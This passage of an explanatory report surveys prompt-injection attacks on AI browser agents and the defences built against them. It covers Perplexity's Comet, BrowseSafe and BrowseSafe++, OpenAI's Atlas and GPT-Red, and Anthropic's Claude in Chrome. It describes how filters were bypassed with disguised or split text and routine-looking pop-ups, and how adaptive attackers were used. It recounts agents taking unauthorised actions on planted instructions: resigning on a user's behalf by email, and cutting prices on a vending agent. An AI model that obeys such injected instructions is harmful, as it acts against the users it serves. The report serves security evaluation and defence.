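The block also covered only files. Programs can often be controlled through web pages that only the computer running them can open, and Comet's agent could open these pages freely. Zenity used this access and locally installed AI tools to take full control of the machine, so even a perfect file block would have left another way to reach the user's files.

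CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported that some of the five vendors issued fixes and others called the behaviour intended, but it did not identify which vendors were in each group. It quoted Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, as saying, "This is not a bug we can patch away." Zenity sells protection against such attacks and had announced $125 million in new funding that week, so it gains from this message. The two bypasses of the file block are still decent evidence for his claim.

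Stav Cohen, who leads Zenity's AI security research, advises users to assume that an attacker will hijack the agent and to remove any access it does not need. Trail of Bits gives similar advice to the companies that build such products.

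## BrowseSafe: a published filter, its bypass and its successor

BrowseSafe, the detector in Comet's layered defence, is unusual because outsiders can examine it. Perplexity released it as a free download in November 2025, along with the pages used to train and test it and a paper written with researchers at Purdue University. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, co-wrote the paper. Trail of Bits, which audited Comet, refers readers to a Perplexity research paper for the company's response. The release let other companies and universities test the filter, but it also let attackers practise against it on their own computers, where Perplexity can't detect them.

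### How the filter scans a page

In *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), the agent uses tools to open pages, read emails or search the web, and developers mark each tool that could return text written by an outsider. Whenever the agent uses a marked tool, the software removes any AI-generated summary from the raw result and sends the rest to the detector. Checking a summary would be risky because the summary may omit a hostile passage or have been influenced by one.

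The detector is a language model that Perplexity made by training Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on harmless pages and pages containing attacks. It reads a page's code and outputs yes or no. According to Perplexity's *BrowseSafe*, the page that accompanies the download, the model can take up to 16,384 tokens, so the software cuts longer pages into pieces and checks each one. If the output for any piece is yes, the software treats the whole page as hostile.

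This rule is cautious, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and the errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of harmless pages that are five pieces long. The pieces don't overlap, and the detector reads each one separately, so it can miss an instruction that an attacker has split between pieces. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future research.

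When the detector flags a page, the software withholds it and gives the agent a short notice instead, so the agent can tell the user or try another route. The notice omits the details of the attack, partly because the agent might repeat them and help the attacker improve the next attempt. BrowseSafe does not read images. Its check runs while the main model plans its next step and usually takes less than a second.

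### What the 91% measured

In *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, The Decoder reported Perplexity's claim of a 91% detection rate and concluded that nearly 10% of attacks would get past the filter. BrowseSafe missed 16% of attacks in the tests that Zhang and colleagues published.

BrowseSafe flagged 84.1% of the attacked pages (its recall), and 97.8% of the pages it flagged contained an attack (its precision). Its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 90.4%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless pages it let through, was 91.2%. Either of these last two could be the source of the 91%, and both are higher than the recall because BrowseSafe rarely flags a harmless page. The Decoder's figures for competing models, such as 35% for the small detector PromptGuard-2, are also F1 scores. PromptGuard-2 caught about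 22% of the attacks.

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for flagging a page to target a false-positive rate of 1%, although the rate calculated from their published scores is closer to 2%. They suggest that a system that can handle false alarms easily could accept a false-positive rate of 5% or even 10% and catch considerably more attacks.

The test pages were more realistic than most. The researchers modelled them on 100,000 anonymised results from a browser agent in actual use and added harmless passages that resembled attacks. Without these passages in its training data, the detector memorised the vocabulary of attacks. But the researchers wrote the attacks themselves and used the same recipes for the training and test pages. When they left some categories out of the training data, the F1 score was 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and 0.788 on attacks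 in unfamiliar parts of a page. The last figure is the most worrying because an attacker can choose where to put the text.

The drop was much larger on another group's data. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that BrowseSafe caught 19.4% of the attacks in their test set, with no false alarms. They were presenting a rival detector, and some of their attacks may have appeared only in screenshots, which BrowseSafe can't read. This probably explains part of the difference, but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

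### Lasso's test

Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa tested the download in December and reported the results in *Red Teaming BrowseSafe* (2025). They work for Lasso, which sells security products for AI systems, and wanted to check Perplexity's promise that developers had "no need to build safety rails from scratch". They installed BrowseSafe over a weekend and ran Lasso's automated attack tool against it, which generates many versions of a hostile request, each with the text disguised differently. Because Perplexity had trained BrowseSafe on web pages, the team wrapped every version in page code.

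BrowseSafe marked 36% of the attempts as safe. It missed disguised text more often than ordinary wording. Underhill (2026), in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*, attributes this to BrowseSafe classifying text without decoding it first. The filter consistently caught one common disguise, perhaps because its training data contained more examples of it.

The 36% miss rate is for the filter alone. Lasso deliberately put no assistant behind it and counted every attack that got past the filter as a successful hack. In Comet, the main model might have failed to decode the text or refused the instruction, or a confirmation request might have stopped the action. The figure also depends on which disguises Lasso used and how often.

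Dror and colleagues overstate their case in places. They write that, according to Perplexity's benchmarks, none of these attacks should have succeeded, but Perplexity's paper reports that one attack in six got through. They also accuse Perplexity of believing that one model can replace a full security architecture. Perplexity's announcement did invite that reading, but Zhang and colleagues present BrowseSafe as one layer among several. Lasso's advice to test the whole agent repeatedly and monitor it while it runs is sensible, though Lasso also sells that testing and monitoring. The post describes no fix from Perplexity and no retest.

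### Attacks from live use

In October 2026, researchers from Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers University published a successor, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages. In 32,187 of them, the attack is one that a deployed browser agent came across while working for users. The other 6,488 reuse most of the original BrowseSafe's invented attacks.

The researchers collected 1.15 million candidate pages from those the agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and the rest came from a daily sample of up to 3,000 pages that matched any of 25 suspicious text patterns. After removing duplicates and masking personal details, the researchers used three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to judge whether each page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from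 its task. Each model voted twice, and a page needed four of the six votes to pass, so at least two models had to agree. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3%.

Another model then replaced the real names, brands and addresses on each page with fictional ones but left the attack's wording unchanged. People checked about a tenth of the results. The researchers converted each page into the four forms that browser agents commonly read: its code (HTML), simplified text (Markdown), the outline that browsers supply to screen readers (the accessibility tree) and a screenshot. They discarded pages on which the attack didn't survive the conversion.

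About 57% of the attacks are in users' posts, shared documents or messages, which Common Crawl mostly misses. The most common goals are unauthorised actions (16,707 pages) and disruption of the user's task (12,995). Data theft accounts for 6,887 pages, but many of those are probably the older invented attacks, nearly all of which were designed to extract data. The attacks also changed over the year, so a filter trained once would gradually become outdated. Texts meant to give the agent a new role rose from 21% of the distinct attacks in late 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026.

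Only 17 of the 38,675 attacks use encoded text, the weakness Lasso found. Attackers may rarely use it because plain wording often works. But the collection also includes only pages that the agent's classifier or a text pattern flagged, so it lacks attacks that both missed. The vote may have removed other attacks that were hard to recognise. Scores on this benchmark therefore measure how well a detector finds the kinds of attacks that existing tools can already find.

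### Why each attacked page has a clean twin

Chen and colleagues paired each attacked page with a copy that lacks the attack but is otherwise identical, including its buttons, help text and other legitimate instructions. They did this to keep a detector from relying on other differences between attacked and harmless pages. For example, a detector trained on attacked forum pages and harmless news pages could score well by learning to tell forums from news sites, and it would then flag harmless forums.

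They used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which consists of one detector for text and another for screenshots. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which is larger the worse the model does. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean twin x⁻, the loss is:

**L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))**

Here f(x) is the detector's raw score for a page. A positive score means an attack is more likely than not.

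BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong or uncertain classifications. For the attacked page, whose correct label is 1, it equals log(1 + e^(−f)), which is close to zero when the score is high and grows as the score falls. For the clean page, whose correct label is 0, it equals log(1 + e^f), which grows as the score rises. The ½ averages the two penalties.

The last term compares the twins directly. Softplus(z) is log(1 + e^z), a smooth curve that stays near zero when z is well below zero and rises steadily when z is above zero. The penalty is therefore small only when the attacked page's score exceeds its twin's by clearly more than the margin m. For the text detector, the researchers set m to 0.5 and λ, the weight of this term, to 0.75.

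For example, a forum page full of legitimate instructions might score 2.0 with the attack and 1.5 without it. The two classification penalties are 0.13 and 1.70, which average 0.91. The gap between the scores equals the margin, so the comparison penalty is 0.75 × 0.69 = 0.52 and the total loss is 1.43. If training lowers the clean page's score to −1.0, the classification average falls to 0.22, the comparison penalty to 0.06, and the total loss to 0.28.

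Anything that raises both scores equally, such as the page's topic, cancels out of the comparison, so the detector can reduce the comparison term only by responding to the attack. The classification terms are still necessary because in use the detector gets a single page with no twin. Chen and colleagues don't report results for a detector trained without the comparison term, so it is unclear how much the term helps.

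The text detector splits a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, scores each one, and gives the page the highest score. The overlap helps the detector catch an instruction that would otherwise be split between two windows, but it can still miss an instruction whose fragments are far apart on the page.

### Scores against frontier models

Chen and colleagues compared BrowseSafe-Guard with 16 general and specialised models on 18,350 test pages, half of which contained attacks. The table gives F1 scores and false-positive rates for some of the strongest models.

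| Detector | F1, HTML | False positives, HTML | F1, Markdown | False positives, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% | 93.26 | 7.40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% | 91.30 | 15.10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% | 88.96 | 21.21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 22.71% | 90.07 | 19.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 25.32% | 89.54 | 20.98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% | 84.89 | 3.77% |

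BrowseSafe-Guard has the highest F1 score on both forms, though it has only 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the first BrowseSafe has about 30 billion. Checking 1,000 pages with it costs about $0.18 in computing, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. Claude Opus 5.5 raised few false alarms but missed roughly a fifth of the attacks on HTML pages.

The comparison somewhat favored BrowseSafe-Guard, which had trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection. The other models worked from a short written policy that Perplexity had published with the first BrowseSafe, and a better prompt might have reduced their false alarms. Chen and colleagues also tested BrowseSafe-Guard only on their own pages, and the first BrowseSafe did far worse when Cao and colleagues tested it on pages of their own.

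BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate was over five times as high on Markdown as on HTML, although both contained the same attacks. A vendor whose assistant reads pages as simplified text such as Markdown can't assume that a score measured on HTML applies to its product.

The screenshot detector reached an F1 score of 93.32 with 6.08% false positives, so it at least partly closes the first BrowseSafe's gap in handling images. The best of the four other models tested on screenshots scored 78.70 and flagged 28% of harmless pages, but none of them was a frontier model.

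### 13,500 false alarms for 98 catches

Most of BrowseSafe-Guard's flags would be false where attacks are rare, even though the filter is accurate. Suppose an assistant reads a million pages and 100 of them are hostile, a share assumed for illustration. BrowseSafe-Guard's results on HTML imply that it catches about 98% of attacks, so it would flag 98 of the 100. It would also flag 1.35% of the other 999,900 pages, raising about 13,500 false alarms, so only one flag in 139 would be real.

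Half the pages in the benchmark are hostile, and when the same detector flags a page there, it is right about 98.6% of the time. If only about one page in 74 were hostile, half of its flags would be false alarms.

Chen and colleagues also report a stricter setting with a false-positive rate of 0.83% on HTML. In the example, this would remove about 5,200 false alarms, still leaving about 8,300, and miss roughly one more attack, which looks like a good trade. GPT-6 Astra, with a false-positive rate of 14.32%, would raise about 143,000 false alarms.

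The way the benchmark was collected gives a hint of how this works in practice. The agent's classifier flagged about 603,000 pages, and the six-vote check accepted only 58,036 pages from all sources, so it confirmed at most about one in ten of the classifier's flags. This is only a rough indication, because Perplexity may have set the classifier to flag pages freely and the vote may have rejected some real attacks.

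How much false alarms matter depends on what the software does with a flag. If it blocks the page, 13,500 tasks may go wrong, but if it sends the page to a slower model for a second check, the user may notice only a delay. Each clean twin comes from a page that somebody had attacked, so the twins are not a random sample of the web, and the false-positive rate on everyday browsing could be higher or lower.

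### Models follow attacks they can recognise

Chen and colleagues tested whether a vendor could do without a separate filter if its main model is good at spotting attacks. They gave 15 models the same attacked pages in two settings. In one, the model only had to say whether the page contained an attack. In the other, it worked as an agent with a user's request, the page and simulated tools, and another model judged whether it had followed the planted instruction.

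The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.83% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%.

The 74.15% is a share of the injections the model followed, not of all the attacks it recognised. Sonnet 5 flagged about 98% of attacked pages in this form, so nearly every injection it followed was bound to be one it had flagged. The result does show that a model that recognises an attack when asked doesn't reliably do so during a task in which nobody asks. Khodayari and colleagues saw a few models identify a planted instruction and follow it within a single answer, and the same gap appears here on a much larger scale.

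The test was also severe, because the judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, even a change of tone or format, and the agent had instructions not to pause for confirmation. The true rate of harmful actions would be lower. The result gives vendors a reason to run detection as a separate step and let ordinary code act on the answer. Checks by the same models would have flagged about three quarters of the injections they went on to follow, though many of the models would also have flagged a good number of harmless pages.

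### When the attacker can revise

Attacks collected from the web are fixed texts, and most did not target a particular agent. Chen and colleagues therefore also used an automated adaptive attacker, which could revise an injection after it failed. It had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The rates below are the shares of tasks on which at least one attempt reached the attacker's goal.

| Agent's model | Original attack | After revision | After revision, goals that change something |
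|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The original attacks succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks and the revised ones on 30.66–95.41%. Low success rates for attacks found in the wild are therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe. Large differences between models were also not visible in the original rates. Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5 looked equally safe against the original attacks, but revised attacks whose goal was to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded about three times as often against Kimi K2 as against GPT-5.5.

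The paper's appendix repeats the experiment with BrowseSafe-Guard protecting the agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector checked each page before the agent read it, and the software replaced any flagged page with a notice. Against the original attacks, the detector blocked 94.53% of the attacked pages and reduced their success rate from 4.00% to 1.37%. But with 64 attempts allowed, the adaptive attacker still succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, compared with 93.55% without the filter.

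Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 got past the detector. In the other 14, the software blocked the page but the attacker still reached the goal, in some cases because the goal was to disrupt the task and the block itself disrupted it. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the agent also completed the user's task, so users would often have had little reason to suspect an attack.

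The filter helped more when the attacker had fewer attempts. After eight attempts, the attack success rate was 60.35% with the filter and 78.91% without it. Slowing an attacker down is useful if the vendor limits attempts or notices someone repeatedly triggering the filter. It would have helped less against Zenity's researchers, who could practise on Comet from their own accounts as often as they liked. The filter also flagged 6.93% of clean pages and reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

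### Pop-ups that look routine

Other detectors have had the same trouble outside Perplexity's tests. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) presents a guard model that reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from VPI-Bench, an existing collection, to 0% in most settings. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested several other defences on VPI-Bench pop-ups, which state the harmful request openly. With these pop-ups, WARD, a detector by Cao and colleagues, reduced the share of completed attacks to zero.

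The researchers then built 360 pages with pop-ups that look like routine website requests, such as a prompt to sign in again. The visible text contains nothing harmful, and the screenshot doesn't show where the button leads. An attacker had up to ten rounds per page to adapt the pop-up to each defence. On average, the attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs, both for agents that work only from screenshots and for those that also receive a list of the page's elements.

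Much of that 92% is due to the agent rather than to the attacker's adjustments. The test used a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which fell for the unadjusted pages in 89% to 92% of runs with no defence. Most defences made little difference even against the unadjusted pages. Cao and colleagues had trained WARD against an adaptive attacker and reported nearly perfect recall on unfamiliar data, but its larger version still let through 87% to 92% of the unadjusted attacks. The adjustments mattered most against SnapGuard, a detector that checks screenshots. They raised the success rate from 16% to 81% for one kind of agent and from 24% to 78% for the other.

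These figures probably overstate the harm to users, because typing any text into a fake sign-in page counted as a success, even if the agent didn't give away a real password. However, when the researchers reused successful pages unchanged against two other models, average success rates ranged from 84% to 95%.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also retrained WARD on their attack pages. The unadjusted attacks then failed every time, but the detector flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other, up from 1.1%. It had apparently learned to treat the pop-ups themselves as hostile. Clean twins are meant to prevent this shortcut, but the benchmark did not include BrowseSafe-Guard.

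## ChatGPT Atlas: OpenAI's cycle of finding attacks and retraining

Perplexity learned of most of Comet's published flaws from outside researchers. OpenAI trained a model to hijack the agent in its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and then trained the agent on the attacks that worked. OpenAI has explained this cycle in some detail but has published much less about how well it protected Atlas, which lasted less than ten months.

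### The launch and its safeguards

OpenAI released Atlas for macOS on October 21, 2025, with a preview of agent mode for subscribers to three paid plans. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access other programs or files on the computer. Zenity's attack on Comet, which stole local files, would not work on an agent with these limits.

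The other safeguards depended more on the user. In logged-out mode, the agent worked without the user's signed-in sessions, so an attacker who took control of it could not act as the user on other sites. Watch Mode made the agent pause on some sensitive sites, such as banks' sites, to check that the user was watching. OpenAI also designed the agent to ask for confirmation before some actions, including making purchases and sending emails.

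Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the company had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions and had added systems to detect and block attacks. He also called prompt injection an unsolved problem, and the launch announcement warned users that the safeguards would not stop every attack.

### Demonstrations in the first days

Users began posting attacks almost at once. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes one that used a web page with buttons that secretly copied a malicious link to the clipboard. If the agent clicked such a button, the link replaced whatever the user had copied. The user might later paste the link and arrive at a fake sign-in page. A filter that looks for hostile instructions might find nothing on such a page. Logged-out mode would not help either, because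 the harm comes when the user pastes the link.

Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that other researchers had changed the agent's behaviour with a few words hidden in a Google Doc. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often such attacks would work. Neither article mentions a fix for them.

Simon Willison, the programmer who had criticised Comet, wrote that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch agent mode carefully at all times. He overlooked the fixed limits on files and downloads. But his criticism was fair for attacks inside the user's own accounts, and users save little work if they have to watch the agent constantly.

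### An attacker that reads the agent's reasoning

On December 22, 2025, OpenAI announced a security update for Atlas after its automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the attacker as a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The model tries attacks, receives a reward when a browser agent carries out the attacker's goal, and gradually does more of what earned the reward.

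The attacker can test a possible injection by sending it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browser agent would reason and act after reading it. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version.

The record helps OpenAI's attacker revise failed attacks. An outsider may learn only that the agent didn't follow the injected instructions, while the record can also show why. The agent may have flagged the email's sender as suspicious, or it may have accepted the email but failed to find the right button, and each failure calls for a different revision. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders the agent's full reasoning, and it hopes this advantage will help its attacker find weaknesses before anyone else does.

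Reinforcement learning suits this work because an attack such as a fraudulent bank transfer takes many steps, and its success or failure is clear only at the end. According to OpenAI, its attacker got agents to carry out harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent's model against the attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed, to teach it to ignore planted instructions and keep to the user's request. OpenAI also uses the records to find weaknesses outside the model and improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it places in the model's context, and other safeguards. If OpenAI notices attackers using a new technique against real users, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same cycle.

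### The resignation letter

OpenAI illustrated the cycle with an attack that its automated attacker had found. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats it as authoritative and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

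Logged-out mode could not have prevented this, because the task requires access to the user's mail. A confirmation request could have prevented it, and the same post lists sending an email among the actions the agent should ask the user to confirm. OpenAI does not explain why that safeguard did not prevent the resignation, or whether it was active in the demonstration.

OpenAI used the attack to harden Atlas. The December update gave all Atlas users a newly trained model and added stronger safeguards around it. The new model protected people who never opened the settings, unlike Comet's list of blocked sites, which each user has to fill in.

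### No success rates before or after

OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before or after the update, either for the resignation letter attack or for the class of attacks that prompted the update. It also didn't report how many attacks the automated attacker had found, or whether the retrained agent refused more harmless requests. The post is good evidence that OpenAI had a process for finding attacks and retraining the agent, and that it shipped a patch, but weak evidence that Atlas became much safer.

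A lower success rate on the same attacks would not have been conclusive either, because OpenAI had trained the new model on attacks of that kind. A better test would let the attacker revise its attacks against the retrained agent, then count how many succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

VentureBeat compared what AI companies publish about prompt injection and found a similar gap. OpenAI had not reported how well its defences held up as an attacker made more attempts, or how much its safeguards added to the model's own resistance.

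### Unsolved, but perhaps less dangerous

In the December post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams, but it expected that finding and patching attacks quickly would reduce the real risk.

Whether fast patching works depends on the attacker. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web came from a few dozen templates, and training an agent on such patterns should help it resist them. An attacker who keeps revising an attack on one valuable target is harder to stop. OpenAI argues that each patch makes the next successful attack more expensive, which is plausible, but it gives no estimate of that cost in the post.

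Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that red teaming and automated searches can catch obvious failures but "don't change the underlying dynamic". He wanted much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. Willison had made a stricter objection in October, writing that in application security "99% is a failing grade" because a motivated attacker will find whatever gets past the guardrails. This standard makes most sense when a filter is the only thing protecting a bank account, and matters less when a fooled agent can do little harm.

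OpenAI moved somewhat closer to its critics' position in March 2026, when it argued in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* that systems that classify incoming text as hostile or harmless usually miss well-developed attacks. One attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, worked in 50% of tests when the user asked for detailed research on the day's email. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting what an attacker can achieve by fooling the agent. It compares this to customer service, where a company expects some callers to deceive its staff and so limits the refunds staff can give.

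OpenAI's check for information about to reach a third party follows this idea, and in Atlas it also covered page visits and bookmarks. The check does not depend on the agent noticing that it has been fooled. It probably would not have stopped the resignation letter, because that attack caused harm without stealing any information.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger automated attacker and gives the kind of figures that the December post lacked. It does not mention Atlas, so these figures don't measure the December update's effect.

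OpenAI trains GPT-Red alongside several defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and still completes its original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could become safe by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

In one test, GPT-Red and human red teamers attacked the older model GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. A vendor relying only on the human testers would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the model was. Before Atlas launched, OpenAI cited thousands of hours of red teaming as one of its protections.

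GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The result supports the approach because it shows that attacks developed in a simulator can work on a real system.

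OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training each of its main models from GPT-5.3 onwards, and used the finished version to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack, called Fake Chain-of-Thought, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in the GPT-5.6 series. OpenAI found no loss in the model's normal abilities.

### The figures for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

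The system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanied the model, includes two older tests based on known attacks. OpenAI reports that scores on the first, in which attacks arrive through connected services such as email, rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to a perfect 1.000 for GPT-5.5. Scores on the second, which covers search and calls to outside tools, rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later dropped both tests because they had become too easy for recent models.

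A perfect score on known attacks can be misleading. The adaptive attacker in the *BrowseSafe++* tests still reached its goal on most tasks against GPT-5.5.

GPT-Red's attacks are a harder test. OpenAI added the results to the GPT-5.6 system card in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the vendor's instructions. Attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts when the instructions came from outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Outside content is the danger for a browser assistant, so the 0.05% rate is a poor measure of browsing risk.

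OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | What the figure measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, instructions in outside content | Share of attempts that succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan | Estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
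| Hostile message board found during a browsing task | Share of runs in which the agent followed the board's instructions | 52% | 0% |

The results in the first two rows are closer than they look because success is measured differently in each. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵. On that assumption, the Gray Swan figures correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra. This conversion is rough because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, but it puts the two tests in a similar range.

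The Gray Swan result is probably the most informative of the three, because the attacks came from a company that specialises in testing AI systems and they also cover data theft and unauthorised payments. But Gray Swan had collected them in competitions in early 2026, before OpenAI released Astra, so nobody had adapted them to that model. A determined attacker would probably achieve a success rate above 8.5%.

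The GPT-Red result has a different limitation, which is that OpenAI both trains and tests its models with GPT-Red, so a model may have learned to resist this attacker's usual methods. OpenAI also repeatedly revised the message board to provoke bad behaviour. If it did this mostly with the older model, the comparison would favour Astra. Even so, the three tests had consistent results, and together they are better evidence for retraining than OpenAI had offered for Atlas. They measure OpenAI's models in test environments, not the browser products built on them. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, with a system card dated November 17, 2026.

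### Why OpenAI withdrew Atlas

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would combine Atlas, the ChatGPT desktop app and its coding tool Codex in one application. By late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had grown tired of running them as separate products, according to *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push* (Harvey, 2026). In July, OpenAI gave Atlas users about 30 days' notice that the browser would stop working.

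OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains the withdrawal as a way to build on Atlas and offer a more capable browser inside ChatGPT, with multiple tabs, downloads and support for signing in to accounts. It mentions security only as a reason for users to leave the old browser, which might stop receiving security updates. OpenAI may have been glad to avoid the constant security maintenance that a whole browser needs, but it did not give this as a reason or connect the decision with prompt injection.

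### What carried over to Chrome

On October 15, 2026, OpenAI gave its Chrome extension many of the abilities Atlas had offered. ChatGPT can now read a user's open tabs when they tag Chrome in a conversation. In Work mode, a setting for longer tasks, it can also send messages, fill in forms, download files and organise tabs, International Business Times reported.

At least one of the original limits is therefore gone, because the agent in Atlas could not download files at launch. The guide to the Codex version of the extension, written before the upgrade, does not mention logged-out mode or Watch Mode either. An extension meant to use the customer's existing sign-ins has little use for a logged-out mode. OpenAI directs people to the desktop app's own browser for public pages that don't require signing in.

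Users of Atlas could stop ChatGPT from seeing a particular site, and the extension has a similar control. OpenAI describes one list of sites the agent must not use and another of sites it may use without asking. For any other site, the user can allow access for the current chat, allow it permanently or refuse. The agent must also ask each time before it uses the browsing history, and the user cannot turn that request off. To upload files from the computer, the user must first change a setting in Chrome.

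Asking the user before the agent visits each new site helps against injections that send the agent to an attacker's server, because the user may notice the unfamiliar address. It does not help against an attack that stays within a site the user has already approved, such as the resignation letter attack, which required access only to the user's email.

For such cases, OpenAI relies partly on a confirmation policy, which is written instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that, in simulated workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra made far fewer such mistakes without the policy, and its rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3% with it.

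The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred in 4.3% of cases without it and 4.5% with it. Because the policy is text that the model has to interpret, an attacker who gets the model to treat an action as routine may also get it to act without asking.

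## Claude in Chrome: how much the filter adds to the model

Anthropic tests its browser assistant with the safeguards off and with them on. The difference between the two attack success rates shows roughly how much the filter adds to the model's own resistance. OpenAI has published attack success rates for its models, but no comparison of Atlas with and without its safeguards.

Claude in Chrome began as a research preview in August 2025. Anthropic opened it to all Max plan subscribers that November, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, and published a comparison of the original safeguards and their replacements.

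### Training, classifiers and human attackers

Anthropic's defence combines training, classifiers and human red teaming. Anthropic says it trains Claude to refuse injections, including some designed to look authoritative or urgent.

The classifiers that scan incoming content look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of a page's interface. When a classifier detects an attack, the software intervenes to guide how Claude behaves from then on, whereas Perplexity's BrowseSafe simply withholds the page. A false alarm may therefore disrupt the user less, because Claude can carry on with the task, but the model still has to act sensibly on the warning.

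Anthropic's human red team keeps attacking the browser agent to find what the training and the classifiers miss. In November 2025 the company wrote that people consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. In a later OpenAI test, GPT-Red did far better than human red teamers, which suggests the opposite, although success in set scenarios isn't quite the same as creativity.

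By mid-2026 Anthropic had also added a check on the agent's actions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a setting called auto mode. This setting combines the classifiers on incoming content, which Anthropic now calls prompt injection probes, with another classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. A tool call is the model's request to the harness to do something, such as click a button or send a message.

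### From 23.6% to 1.4%

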